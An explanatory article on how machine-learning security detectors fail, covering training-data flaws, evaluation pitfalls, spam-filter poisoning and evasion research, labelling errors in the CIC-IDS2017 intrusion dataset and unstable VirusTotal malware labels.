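# Adversarial attacks and training-data quality as limits on machine learning in cybersecurity

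## How security models learn, and the ways they can be misled

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples. To make a detector for malware (malicious software), engineers gather programs that they believe to be harmful or harmless and run an algorithm that searches for measurable differences between the two groups. The result is a model that can classify new programs. Email providers use such models to detect spam, antivirus companies to detect malicious files, and network operators to detect intrusions. Hand-written rules can do the same jobs, but people have to keep rewriting them because attackers change their attacks quickly. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (Ceschin, Gomes and colleagues, 2020) cites a figure from Gmail that 68% of the phishing emails it blocks differ from one day to the next.

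Machine learning theory usually assumes that training examples and later inputs come from the same source in the same proportions. In security, this assumption often fails by accident because representative data is hard to get and even harder to label. Attackers who know that a detector exists can also violate the assumption deliberately by changing their malware to evade detection or, sometimes, by tampering with the training examples.

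### One detector, from collection to use

Engineers building a malware detector for Windows cannot draw a sample from everything their customers will ever run, so they collect what is available, perhaps malware from a public archive and harmless programs from a software store. If these files differ from the ones the detector will later scan, the collection has a sampling bias. Some sampling bias is inevitable. A more avoidable kind comes from combining unrelated sources, because the model may learn to tell the sources apart. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) describes an Android malware detector that had partly learned to recognise app stores.

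Each file then needs a label, malicious or benign. The label is only someone's record of the ground truth, meaning what the file really is. Analysts could examine a few hundred programs by hand but not a million, so researchers commonly use the verdicts of antivirus products through VirusTotal, a service that scans a file with more than sixty of them. Those verdicts conflict and change over time. Ceschin and colleagues point to research in which labels took 20 or 30 days to settle after a new threat appeared. Another shortcut is to label everything from an official store as benign, but stores sometimes carry infected programs, so a model trained on those labels learns to treat some malicious behaviour as normal.

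A learning algorithm works on numbers, so engineers have to turn each program into a list of them. Ceschin and colleagues distinguish three things: the raw data, which is the file itself; attributes, which are facts extracted from the file, such as header fields or a log of its actions; and features, which are the numbers the model receives. If something irrelevant happens to differ between the malicious and benign files, the algorithm will use this spurious correlation, because nothing in the data marks the difference as irrelevant. For example, a network dataset in which most attacks come from one region can produce a model that mostly just recognises that region's addresses.

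Authorship attribution, which tries to identify programmers by their coding style, shows how large the effect can be. Arp and colleagues took 1,632 files that 204 contestants had written for a Google programming competition in 2017. Many contestants paste a personal template into every entry, whether or not the entry uses it. When the researchers removed the unused code from the test files, the accuracy of two leading attribution methods fell by 48%. After retraining on files without unused code, the methods scored only 6% and 7% below their original accuracy, so they could still identify programmers by style without relying on the unused template code.

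Before training, engineers set part of the data aside as a test. The test is valid only if no information from it reaches the training. Researchers call a breach data leakage, or data snooping, and some breaches are hard to notice. For example, one common way of turning text into numbers weights each string by its rarity across the whole collection. If engineers compute these weights before splitting the data, the training features already contain information about the test files. People also clean their data in ways that no deployed product could, for instance by dropping programs that only a few antivirus engines flag, which removes many of the hard cases.

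Tests of security models can also mislead when they ignore the order in which threats appeared. Standard cross-validation splits the data into several parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the rest. This is usually fine for photographs, but a malware model may train on files from 2019 and be tested on files from 2017, with knowledge of threats that did not exist in 2017. Ceschin and colleagues note that DREBIN, a widely used collection of Android apps, does not record when its malware appeared, which leaves every study that relies on it open to this error.

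Most models produce a score, and engineers choose a threshold above which the product raises an alert. A lower threshold catches more malware but also raises more false alarms about harmless software. Choosing the threshold that works best on the test data is another form of leakage, which engineers can easily prevent by using a validation set kept apart from both the training and test data.

After a model is released, new malware and new legitimate software appear and its accuracy decays, which is called concept drift. Retraining helps, but it needs fresh labels, which come late because somebody has to supply them. Attackers can poison the model by planting or altering examples during collection, labelling or retraining. They can also leave the model as it is and disguise the file they want to get past it, which is called evasion.

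### Counting the errors

Four counts describe a detector's results: malicious items flagged (true positives, TP), malicious items missed (false negatives, FN), benign items flagged (false positives, FP) and benign items not flagged (true negatives, TN). The usual performance measures are calculated from these counts.

- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of malicious items that the model flags.
- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of benign items that it wrongly flags.
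- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged items that are malicious.
- F1 score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low.

Mislabelled training data can sharply reduce a classifier's precision while hardly affecting its recall. In one test, Arp and colleagues flipped 9.7% of the labels in the DREBIN training data at random and trained a standard classifier. Recall went from 93% to 94%, but precision fell from 90% to 34%. An automatic method for finding suspect labels then caught 84% of the flipped ones, after which precision returned to 89% and recall slipped to about 86%. (The paper's F1 scores of 0.955, 0.727 and 0.933 are higher than these figures imply, apparently because they average over the benign class too. For malware alone, F1 falls from 0.91 to 0.50 and recovers to 0.87.) This recovery is encouraging, but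 random flips are probably easier to find than real labelling mistakes, which tend to fall on ambiguous files where a cleaning method has less evidence to use.

Precision also depends on something outside the detector, namely how rare attacks are. Write b for the base rate, the share of all events that are malicious, R for recall and F for the false-positive rate. Out of N events, bN are malicious, and the detector flags bRN of them. The other (1 − b)N are benign, and it flags (1 − b)FN of those. Dividing the true alerts by all alerts, N cancels:

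P(malicious given alert) = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F)

On a network with a million events a day, 100 of them malicious, a detector with 99% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would raise 99 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, because 999,900 of the events are benign. Its precision would be about 9%, meaning that roughly ten of every eleven alerts would be false. Perfect recall would raise precision only from 9.0% to 9.1%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would raise it to about 50%.

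This problem may not appear in laboratory tests. On a test set that is half malware, the same detector has a precision of 99.9%. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is an even worse guide, because a program that never raised an alert on the million-event network would be 99.99% accurate.

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) showed that when intrusions are rare, even a low false-positive rate can make most alarms false. Its example is an imagined site with a few dozen computers that log 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. A detector that catches both intrusions and has a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 would raise about one false alarm a day. At a rate of one in 1,000, it would raise about a hundred, and only 2% of alarms would be real. Axelsson expected staff to stop paying attention well before that point,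 but the evidence came from power stations, paper mills and similar plants because nobody had yet run the experiment on security staff. The two intrusions a day were also an assumption, though the arithmetic holds for any low base rate. Axelsson saw no reason for the base rate to rise, because faster computers would produce more log entries without producing more intruders.

### Accidents and attacks

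A wrong label does the same damage to a model whether a careless researcher or an attacker introduced it. An accidental error stays fixed once corrected, but an attacker will look for another way in. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, therefore classifies only deliberate attacks.

Analysing such attacks requires a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The attacker may want the model to err in their favour, for example by classifying malware as harmless. They may instead want to make the model useless to its owner, for example by flooding it with false alerts, or to extract private information about the training data or the model itself. Some attackers can alter the training examples, their labels, the model's parameters, its source code or the inputs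 it receives in use, while others can only submit queries. Their knowledge ranges from white-box attacks, where they know the whole system, to black-box attacks, where they see only the outputs. In between, an attacker might know which features the model uses but not its training data.

Evasion requires control over an input at the time of use, while poisoning requires some control over training. A backdoor requires both, because the attacker first teaches the model to err on inputs that contain a chosen pattern, called the trigger, and later has to put that trigger into a real input.

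The choice of threat model for testing depends partly on the purpose of the test. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical because they require so little of the attacker. Arp and colleagues prefer that researchers assume a white-box attacker who adapts to the defence, following the principle in cryptography that security should not depend on keeping a design secret. The history of defences against evasion supports the stricter test. Many seemed to withstand existing attacks but failed against stronger ones, and one research group bypassed 13 published defences with attacks designed for the purpose.

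The early cases involved spam filters. A Bayesian filter scores each word by how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, then combines the scores of the words in a message. Vendors of competing products warned that spammers could "poison" such filters by padding their messages with innocent words. Paul Graham, who did much to establish the method, had argued in 2002 that the most innocent words, such as the names of one's friends, differ for every recipient and that spammers cannot find them out. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes two attacks on a filter called POPFile, both demonstrated at the 2004 MIT Spam Conference. The first added random words and failed, as the filter let through only 0.04% of the altered messages. The second used a hidden image to report when a message had arrived, and a second Bayesian filter to learn from those reports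 which words helped. It worked, but it took 10,000 messages to a single user, and blocking remote images in email stops it.

Despite the name, both demonstrations would now be called evasion, because they altered the messages and left the filter's training alone. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked the training itself in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. Their target was SpamBayes, a popular filter, in an organisation that regularly retrains it on incoming mail. The attack messages contained very large numbers of words that also occur in legitimate mail. The organisation correctly labelled these messages as spam, which raised the spam scores of ordinary words until the filter mistook ordinary mail for spam. An attacker who supplied 1% of 10,000 training messages could make the filter useless. The attack was conspicuous, though, because at 2% of the messages,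 the attack messages held six or seven times as many words as all the original data. Nelson and colleagues also tried a defence that measures each message's effect on training and rejects the harmful ones, and it made the attack much less effective.

Vassilev and colleagues date the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that generates signatures for computer worms, and the first against spam filters to 2008, but the idea is somewhat older. Graham-Cumming describes a 2004 report by Stern, Mason and Shepherd in which adding common English words to the spam used for training and testing cut one filter's precision from 84% to 67%. Poisoning a filter so that it lets spam through looks much harder than making it block legitimate mail. In Graham-Cumming's own trial, it took 341,700 extra messages to get 101 of 3,417 spam messages past a filter. The filters and set-ups differ too much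 for a strict comparison, and Nelson and colleagues thought an attacker whose messages entered training as legitimate mail could do considerably more.

### How common the flaws are in published research

Arp and colleagues checked 30 papers for ten pitfalls to find out how often research on security models contains avoidable errors. The papers were published over the preceding decade at the four leading security conferences, and covered malware, network intrusion, vulnerable code, social-network abuse and several other subjects.

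| Stage | Pitfall | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Collection and labelling | Sampling bias | The data does not represent what the model will meet |
| | Label inaccuracy | Labels are wrong or unstable |
| Design and learning | Data snooping | Training draws on information unavailable in practice |
| | Spurious correlations | The model separates the classes by irrelevant artefacts |
| | Biased parameter selection | Settings such as the threshold depend on the test data |
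| Evaluation | Inappropriate baseline | The comparison omits simpler or competing methods |
| | Inappropriate performance measures | The measures ignore practical needs, such as few false alarms |
| | Base-rate fallacy | The interpretation ignores how rare attacks are |
| Deployment | Lab-only evaluation | The study never addresses practical limits |
| | Inappropriate threat model | The study ignores attacks on the model itself |

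Two reviewers from a pool of six read each paper independently, then discussed it with a third present to settle disputes. Their agreement before discussion was 0.832 on Krippendorff's alpha, where values above 0.8 count as reliable. When in doubt, they ruled in the paper's favour.

Every paper had at least three of the pitfalls. Sampling bias was at least partly present in 90% of them and data snooping in 73%. Inappropriate threat models, lab-only evaluations and inappropriate performance measures each appeared in more than half. The papers discussed only 22% of the instances.

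The team also wrote to 135 of the papers' authors, and 49 replied, covering 13 of the 30 papers. All of them accepted that their work might suffer from at least one pitfall, and they admitted to 2.77 on average. Of those who replied, 92% agreed that lab-only evaluation is frequent in the field, and 77% said the same of the base-rate fallacy, which the reviewers had marked as present in only 10% of the papers. Forty-four percent neither agreed nor disagreed that data snooping is easy to avoid. The authors who replied were likely the more receptive ones, so their admissions probably overstate agreement among the whole group.

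The 90% figure also needs careful interpretation, because nearly all security data has some sampling bias and a paper with this flaw can still reach a correct conclusion. The reviewers also chose the 30 papers as representative examples rather than at random. The systems the team rebuilt provide stronger evidence that the pitfalls matter. A small linear model beat a neural network at finding vulnerable code, and a simple outlier test on packet frequency beat a deep-learning intrusion detector on the detector's own data.

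The review covers research up to 2020, before large language models, the systems behind chatbots, spread through the field. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up involving some of the same researchers, examined all 72 papers on language models and security that appeared at leading security and software-engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. It used a revised list of nine pitfalls, so its percentages are not directly comparable with the review's. Every paper had at least one pitfall, and the papers discussed 15.7% of the instances of these pitfalls. Data leakage was present or likely in about 65% of the papers. In more than half of those it was only likely, because the makers of commercial models no longer disclose their training data and outsiders cannot check whether it included a public test set. The most common pitfall, new to the list, was not specifying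 the model precisely enough. Evertz and colleagues could not tell exactly which version was used in 74% of the papers. In a re-run of a published hate-speech detector, recall ranged from 41% to 82% across three versions of GPT-4.

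## A network intrusion dataset with wrong labels: CIC-IDS2017

Organisations seldom publish recordings of their network traffic because they contain confidential information. Researchers who build intrusion detectors therefore rely on a few public datasets, most of them recorded in laboratories. One of the most popular is CIC-IDS2017, from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity at the University of New Brunswick. The paper that introduced it had more than 2,300 Google Scholar citations by April 2023 (Catillo, Pecchia and Villano, 2023, *Machine Learning on Public Intrusion Datasets*). Researchers reported near-perfect detection on the dataset for years before anyone checked the recorded packets and found that many of its examples were badly built or wrongly labelled.

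### How the dataset was made

The Institute wanted to replace older datasets that had outdated attacks, too little variety or missing packet contents. Sharafaldin, Lashkari and Ghorbani (2018), in *Toward Generating a New Intrusion Detection Dataset and Intrusion Traffic Characterization*, describe a victim network with three servers, ten PCs and a firewall, and a separate attack network with four PCs. Software on the victim PCs produced the harmless traffic by imitating the web browsing, file transfers, remote logins and email of 25 users.

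A port on the main switch copied all traffic from Monday 3 July to Friday 7 July 2017. Monday was free of attacks. From Tuesday the team ran attacks on a schedule:

- Tuesday: password guessing against file-transfer and remote-login services.
- Wednesday: four denial-of-service (DoS) attacks, which tie up a server so that it cannot answer real users, and Heartbleed, which reads a server's memory through a bug in its encryption software.
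- Thursday: attacks on a web application, then "infiltration", in which a victim opens an infected file and the attacker explores the network from inside.
- Friday: a botnet (infected machines under remote control), port scans, which look for open services, and a distributed DoS (DDoS) attack from several machines.

The recording came to about 50 gigabytes of packets. Few detectors work on packets directly, so the Institute used the program CICFlowMeter to group them into flows. A flow is roughly one conversation between two computers. It consists of the packets that share a pair of addresses, a pair of ports and a protocol within a time limit, here 120 seconds. The sender of the first packet counts as the source. The program computes about 80 features for each flow, such as its duration, the number of packets in each direction and the average gap between packets. The published files contain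 2,830,743 flows.

The labels came from the attack schedule. A flow between an attacker's address and a victim's address during an attack received the name of that attack, and all other flows were labelled benign. Nobody checked whether each flow contained anything malicious. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity assessed the dataset against eleven quality criteria, including labelling, and reported that it met them all. On the Institute's *Intrusion detection evaluation dataset (CIC-IDS2017)* page, the evidence for the labelling criterion is that the paper lists the labels for each day, which doesn't show whether they are correct.

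### How one connection became three flows

The most widespread error came from a misreading of how connections end in TCP, the protocol that carries most web, email and file traffic. When one computer has finished sending data, it sends a packet marked FIN. The other can still send data, and the connection ends only after both have sent a FIN. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021) read CICFlowMeter's source code and found that it closed the flow at the first FIN, so any later packets in the same connection started a new flow.

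Suppose that on Tuesday the attacker's machine connects to the web server, tries some passwords and hangs up. Rosay, Cheval and colleagues (2022), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, traced what CICFlowMeter does with a connection of this kind:

| Flow | Packets in it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opening exchange, password attempts, attacker's FIN | Attack |
| 2 | Server's acknowledgement and the server's own FIN | Attack in some cases, benign in others |
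| 3 | Attacker's last acknowledgement | Attack in some cases, benign in others |

The second and third flows look much like the end of any legitimate connection. Labeling them as attacks trains the model to treat a normal connection ending as password guessing. If other leftover flows just like them are labeled benign, the model also receives contradictory examples.

The error could also hide a real attack. When a leftover flow timed out, CICFlowMeter sometimes wrongly recorded the server as the source of the next flow between the same addresses and ports. The labelling rule depended on direction, so it could label that flow benign even if the flow was full of password attempts.

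Leftovers made up 25.9% of the whole dataset and about half of some attack classes. After Engelen and colleagues rejoined them to their connections, the number of flows from password guessing against the file-transfer service fell from 7,934 to 3,984, while the botnet class grew from 1,956 flows to 2,208. Such increases occurred partly because some attack flows regained their correct label. The rest came from a second repair, which was needed because CICFlowMeter had also ignored the RST packets that abort a connection and had merged separate connections.

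### Empty attacks, missing attacks and a broken tool

Labelling by address and time creates errors even when the flows are correct. Most of the flows labelled as web password guessing or cross-site scripting (planting hostile code in a web page) carried no data from the attacker. The real attacks were in a few long flows that each held many attempts. About two thirds of the botnet connections had been refused. Engelen and colleagues relabelled the flows without attacker data and the refused connections as "attempted", which reduced web password guessing from 1,365 flows to 151, cross-site scripting from 679 to 27 and the botnet from 2,208 to 738.

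Whether an empty connection from an attacker should be labelled an attack depends on what the detector is for. An analyst who saw thousands of them together would rightly be suspicious, but a detector that judges each flow separately has no evidence of an attack in an empty one, so Engelen and colleagues removed the attack label. Rosay and colleagues appear to have kept it in their own corrected version, since they count 1,360 flows of web password guessing, nine times as many as Engelen and colleagues count from the same packets.

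Other attacks had no attack label. According to the Institute's schedule, an infected Windows Vista machine scanned the rest of the victim network on Thursday afternoon, but Rosay and colleagues found many flows from that afternoon that looked like a port scan and were labelled benign. They could not determine which flows were attacks, so they dropped the whole afternoon. One of the dataset's creators told them that the labelling had used a proprietary package that is not public. *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances it makes* (Lanvin, Gimenez and colleagues, 2022) also reports unlabelled attacks, along with duplicated and misordered packets in the recording.

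The published files also contain 34 miscalculated features and four that duplicate others, according to Rosay and colleagues. Some non-IP packets were misread as IP packets, which produced flows from 8.0.6.4, an address that no machine on the network had. The published files came from an early version of CICFlowMeter that the Institute never released, so nobody can reproduce them exactly.

DoS Hulk, the largest attack class, accounts for 230,124 flows, about 41% of all attack flows in the version that Engelen and colleagues rebuilt to match the original. The tool is supposed to make a web server hold connections open, but the outdated copy used for this dataset sent requests to close them, which made the attack ineffective. Relabelling cannot fix this, because the packets come from an attack that did not work.

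### How the corrections changed the scores

Engelen and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on three versions of the data. The table shows its F1 scores on a held-out quarter of each version.

| Class | Original | Flows repaired | Empty attacks relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoS Hulk | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Port scan | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Botnet | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
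| Web password guessing | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Cross-site scripting | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| SQL injection (hostile database commands) | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Weighted average | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The errors survived largely because most papers report an average, and the relabelling did not change the average (bottom row). The gains in the rows above are smaller than they look, because the relabelling changed the test data as well as the training data and removed the most confusing flows from the attack classes. Scores for the smallest classes mean little because they are based on so few flows (the SQL injection test had three).

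On the original data, the model recognised botnet traffic largely by the RST packets of refused connections. It could also tell the leftover traffic of different attacks apart by quirks of the attack tools. For one slow DoS attack, correcting the data raised the F1 score only from 0.98 to 0.99, but the model began to use the time between packets, as a human analyst would. Its earlier score had relied on less meaningful features. The corrected data still left some doubt, because the absence of RST packets was now an important sign of the botnet.

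Rosay and colleagues tested seven models on the original data and on their own version. They used equal class sizes in both and merged all attacks into one class for scoring. All seven models improved, but by very different amounts. The random forest's accuracy rose only from 99.90% to 99.96%, while that of linear discriminant analysis, a much simpler method, rose from 88.10% to 96.59%. The false-positive rate fell from 1.58% to 0.12% for a small neural network and from 4.33% to 0.38% for a linear support vector machine. These reductions matter more than the accuracy figures because, when attacks are rare, even a low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than real ones. The uneven gains also suggest that the errors in the original data had distorted comparisons between methods by making simple models look worse than they were.

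### When the test is too easy

A dataset with accurate labels can still be an easy test. In *Pillars of Sand*, Engelen, Flood and colleagues (2022) examined the 67 attack classes in five popular intrusion datasets, including this one, and found problems in 57. The most common problem was repetitive attack traffic, which affected 27 classes, and 20 classes contained mislabelled data. For almost every class, the attack flows barely overlapped with the benign ones. A neural network that compared pairs of flows could tell nearly all the classes apart with 95% accuracy after training on 200 examples.

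On data like that, a sophisticated detector may perform no better than a simple one. Arp and colleagues showed this with Kitsune, a well-known intrusion detector, using a different recording that Kitsune's developers had released. It covers 119 minutes on a Wi-Fi network of three PCs and nine smart devices, during which the Mirai botnet starts to spread. Kitsune computes 115 features for each packet and feeds them to 12 autoencoders, small neural networks that learn to reproduce normal traffic and reproduce unusual traffic poorly. A thirteenth autoencoder combines their results.

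The rival method used one feature, the number of packets in a 10-second window. It took the lower and upper quartiles of that number in clean traffic, Q1 and Q3, and flagged every packet in a window outside these limits:

lower limit = Q1 − 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1)

upper limit = Q3 + 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1)

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this simple baseline had a recall of 99.6%, against 88.2% for Kitsune. Without the baseline, Kitsune's result would have looked like evidence for autoencoders. The attack produced very heavy traffic in this recording, but in practice the infection would probably be a tiny part of the traffic, and Arp and colleagues do not suggest using the baseline to catch Mirai there. All benign activity also appears to stop when the attack begins, after 74 minutes, which made them suspect that somebody had joined separate recordings.

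### Resisting altered attacks and catching new ones

Zaro (2026) used a corrected release of CIC-IDS2017 in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* to study what a good score on known attacks implies about performance on unknown ones. Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022) had produced that release in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* by extending the earlier repairs. Zaro removed incomplete flows, then another 384,774 flows, nearly all exact duplicates. Of the 1,715,197 unique flows that remained, 1,432,904 were benign. The attack flows were 171,634 DoS, 95,144 DDoS, 7,695 port scan, 6,933 password guessing, 736 botnet, 104 web attack, 36 infiltration and 11 Heartbleed.

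A program that labelled every flow benign would be right on 1,432,904 of 1,715,197 flows, for an accuracy of 83.5% and a recall of zero. A detector that caught every DoS and DDoS flow, raised no false alarms and missed all the other attacks would score 99.1% accuracy and 94.5% recall. Researchers can also make the task easier or harder by merging or dropping small classes. *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) compared the class counts in papers that used the dataset and found no two alike.

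Zaro left out infiltration and Heartbleed because those classes were too small, and trained four detectors on the other six attack families. Two were built from decision trees (a random forest and XGBoost) and two were neural networks (a convolutional network and a transformer). Zaro set each detector's threshold for a false-positive rate of 1%. All four had a recall of at least 99.9% on known attacks.

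One test measured resistance to evasion. Zaro took flows from known attacks and searched for small changes that would get them past the detector. The search could alter the 42 of 82 features that an attacker can influence by choosing what to send and when, and could at most roughly double a typical feature's value. The other test measured detection of new attacks, often called zero-day attacks. Zaro removed each attack family from the training data in turn, retrained the detector each time and measured its recall on the missing family.

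| Recall at a 1% false-positive rate | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks, altered (worst case found) | 99.7% | 99.7% | 90.9% | 94.6% |
| Unseen DDoS | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Unseen DoS | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Unseen port scans | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Unseen password guessing | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
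| Unseen families, mean of all six | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% |

Zaro originally planned to use altered attacks as a substitute for new ones and the missing families only as a check, which failed.

The tests give different results because they examine different regions of the data. An altered flow starts from an attack that the model already detects and moves a limited distance from it. If the model still detects the flow, the boundary between benign and malicious is not too close to that attack. A new family may lie far from every known attack, in a region that the model has not learned to treat as malicious. A detector that flagged only traffic resembling a DoS attack would do very well on altered DoS flows but miss every port scan. All four models detected DDoS easily, probably because it resembles DoS, which was still in the training data.

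Robustness was not a reliable guide to the better detector either. The two tree models were equally robust, but XGBoost caught only about half as large a share of the unseen attacks as the random forest. The results also depended heavily on chance. In five runs with different random samples of the data, the random forest caught more than 80% of unseen port scans twice and about a quarter three times. The botnet and web-attack results, which count towards the mean, are based on only 221 and 32 test flows per run.

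One objection is that the altered flows were lists of numbers, and most of them broke simple arithmetic, for instance with a byte rate that did not match the bytes and duration. Zaro repeated most of the searches with these relations enforced, and the gap between the two tests hardly changed. This still does not prove that real packets could produce such flows, and that problem matters even more for malware. The neural networks were also robust only to modest changes. When the search could multiply a typical feature by about five, the convolutional network's recall fell to 18.7%, while the tree models' recall stayed above 98%.

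The random split is also a concern because it puts nearly identical flows from one attack session into both training and test data. Zaro retrained three of the models on the earliest 70% of each family and tested them on the rest. The gap was still 29 to 62 percentage points. The models' false-positive rates rose from about 1% to between 1.4% and 1.6%, even though the whole recording lasts only five days.

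### Remedies, and the limits of a testbed

Most of the corrections were possible only because the Institute had published the packets as well as the flows. Anyone with the packets can rebuild the flows with a different program, as *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) did for this dataset and another. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), a survey, lists repaired versions of both CIC-IDS2017 and its 2018 successor, which CICFlowMeter had also processed. But because several corrected versions now circulate, results cannot be compared across papers unless each paper states exactly which version it used.

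*Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024) points out that even the patched CICFlowMeter lacks the standard rule for cutting off long-running flows, which ordinary network equipment applies. If a company trained a model on the rebuilt dataset and then ran it on flows from its own routers, the model would receive flows constructed differently from those it was trained on.

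Better labelling requires evidence from the flow itself as well as the attack schedule, and the labelling rules need to be public. Liu and colleagues released the code that assigns their labels, so others can dispute a particular label without guessing how it was chosen. Catillo and colleagues would also like a tool that traces any flow record back to its packets. With one, a researcher could check a suspicious "attack" and see within minutes that it was only two packets closing a connection.

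The most demanding check is to train on one network and test on another. Catillo and colleagues cite several studies in which detectors transferred poorly even between similar attacks. Zaro's second experiment, on the 2018 dataset, is a weaker check because its models were newly trained on that dataset. It showed the same kind of gap, though a smaller one for the tree models (16.5 points for the random forest and 28.1 for XGBoost, against 67.9 for the convolutional network).

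None of this can add traffic that the testbed never contained. The benign traffic imitates 25 people using five kinds of service, so it has few of the odd but harmless events that cause false alarms in a real company. The attacks came from a handful of machines running public tools, perhaps with a single configuration each, and a model may learn to recognize those configurations. The dataset covers only five days, which is too short to study concept drift. Catillo and colleagues also cite work showing that the dataset's DoS attacks have little effect on a well-configured server, so even a detector that caught all of them would prevent little harm on such a server.

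## Malware labels taken from VirusTotal: disagreement, change and forgery

Most malware researchers rely on VirusTotal to label their files, because they have no attack schedule to work from. The service returns a separate verdict from each antivirus product, or engine, and researchers combine the verdicts into one label. They usually choose a number t, called the VirusTotal threshold, and label a file malicious if at least t engines flag it.

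Researchers do not agree on how many VirusTotal engines must flag a file before it is labelled malicious. *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 115 papers from 2008 to 2018 that used VirusTotal. Of the 93 that explained their method, 82 used a threshold. Fifty of those set it at one engine, while a few required 40 engines or half of all engines. Ten papers trusted a hand-picked group of reputable engines, but the groups differed from paper to paper. Of the 115 papers, 104 took only one snapshot of the verdicts.

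### One file, several labels

In *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection*, Salem (2020) analysed 200 Android apps by hand and followed their VirusTotal reports from July to November 2019. On 27 September, five engines flagged one of the malicious apps. A researcher using a threshold of 2 or 4 engines would have labelled it malicious, while one using a threshold of 15 would have labelled it benign. Six weeks later only three engines flagged it, so a researcher using a threshold of 4 would also have wrongly labelled it benign.

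The table adds a second malicious app from the same study and a piece of adware from Salem, Banescu and Pretschner (2020), in *Maat*.

| App | Date of scan | Engines flagging it | Threshold 2 | Threshold 4 | Threshold 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First app | 27 September 2019 | 5 | Malicious | Malicious | Benign |
| | 8 November 2019 | 3 | Malicious | Benign | Benign |
| Second app | 27 September 2019 | 6 | Malicious | Malicious | Benign |
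| | 8 November 2019 | 1 | Benign | Benign | Benign |
| Adware | 2013 | 0 | Benign | Benign | Benign |
| | 2018 | 17 | Malicious | Malicious | Malicious |
| | April 2019 | 10 | Malicious | Malicious | Benign |

The adware had been labeled benign in a public research dataset, which was reasonable because no engine flagged it at the time. Salem and colleagues noticed the error only because their own detector's label for a nearly identical app differed from the dataset's.

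The first two apps lost detections mainly because VirusTotal left engines out of their later reports. ESET-NOD32, Fortinet and Ikarus had flagged both apps in September, but all three were missing from the November reports. Over the same weeks, VirusTotal added Ikarus or Fortinet to the reports of other apps. Salem could find no reason for the changes. The changes matter because only five engines, including these three, labelled at least 90% of apps correctly in every mixed or malicious collection the Maat study examined.

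But an engine that flagged nothing would meet that 90% standard on one of the collections, which held 90 benign apps and 10 malicious ones. BitDefender met it even though its VirusTotal version, which appeared to be a product for old Windows systems, detected none of the ten. When Salem installed BitDefender's Android app instead, it detected two of the ten and more than half of the malicious apps in an older collection.

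### How often verdicts change

A verdict may change for a good reason, such as when an engine misses a new threat and starts to flag it after an update. To find out how many changes are of this kind, Zhu and colleagues had 65 engines rescan 14,423 Windows files daily for more than a year. The files all first reached VirusTotal on 31 August 2018, and about half had at least one detection on the first day.

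The engines reversed their verdicts 2.57 million times. Of these reversals, 68% came in pairs, in which a verdict changed and then changed back the next day. About two thirds of all reversals coincided with an update to the engine. In another 15%, the same version of an engine, with the same update date, gave different verdicts on consecutive days for no visible reason.

These reversals affect the final label much less if the threshold is neither very low nor very high. The following shares of files received both labels at some point in the year:

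| Threshold | Files whose label changed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 41.6% |
| 2 | 3.1% |
| 40 | 30.2% |
| 50 | 45.0% |

Any threshold from 2 to 31 engines kept the share below 10%. A threshold of one engine, the most common choice in the literature, was therefore among the worst, because a glitch in a single engine is enough to change the label.

A stable label can still be wrong. To test correctness, Zhu and colleagues made 120 new ransomware files by obfuscating four known ransomware programs (scrambling their code so that it is hard to read). They compared these with 156 ordinary harmless programs and 80 harmless programs obfuscated with the same tools. Thresholds between 2 and 15 separated the ransomware from the ordinary programs well, but no threshold reliably separated it from the obfuscated harmless ones. Precision reached 95% only at thresholds of about 45 to 55, where the label missed around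 half of the ransomware. Many engines, including reputable ones such as Microsoft and Symantec, seemed to treat obfuscation itself as a sign of malware. Legitimate companies also obfuscate software to prevent copying, so this error could mislabel a whole class of harmless programs as malware in a training set. However, the test covered only ransomware and two obfuscation tools, so the figures may not apply to other malware.

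### Votes that are not independent

A threshold counts each engine's verdict as independent evidence. Suppose four engines each wrongly flag 1% of harmless files. All four would flag one harmless file in 100 million if their errors were independent, but one in 100 if they were copies of the same engine.

Some VirusTotal engines nearly duplicate each other's verdicts. Zhu and colleagues found a group of six, including BitDefender, GData and Emsisoft, in which any given pair had, on average, nearly identical sequences of verdicts for 98% of the files. If all six wrongly flagged a file, it would meet a threshold of 2 or 4 engines. Some other overlaps arise because AVG and Avast belong to one company and ZoneAlarm uses Kaspersky's engine.

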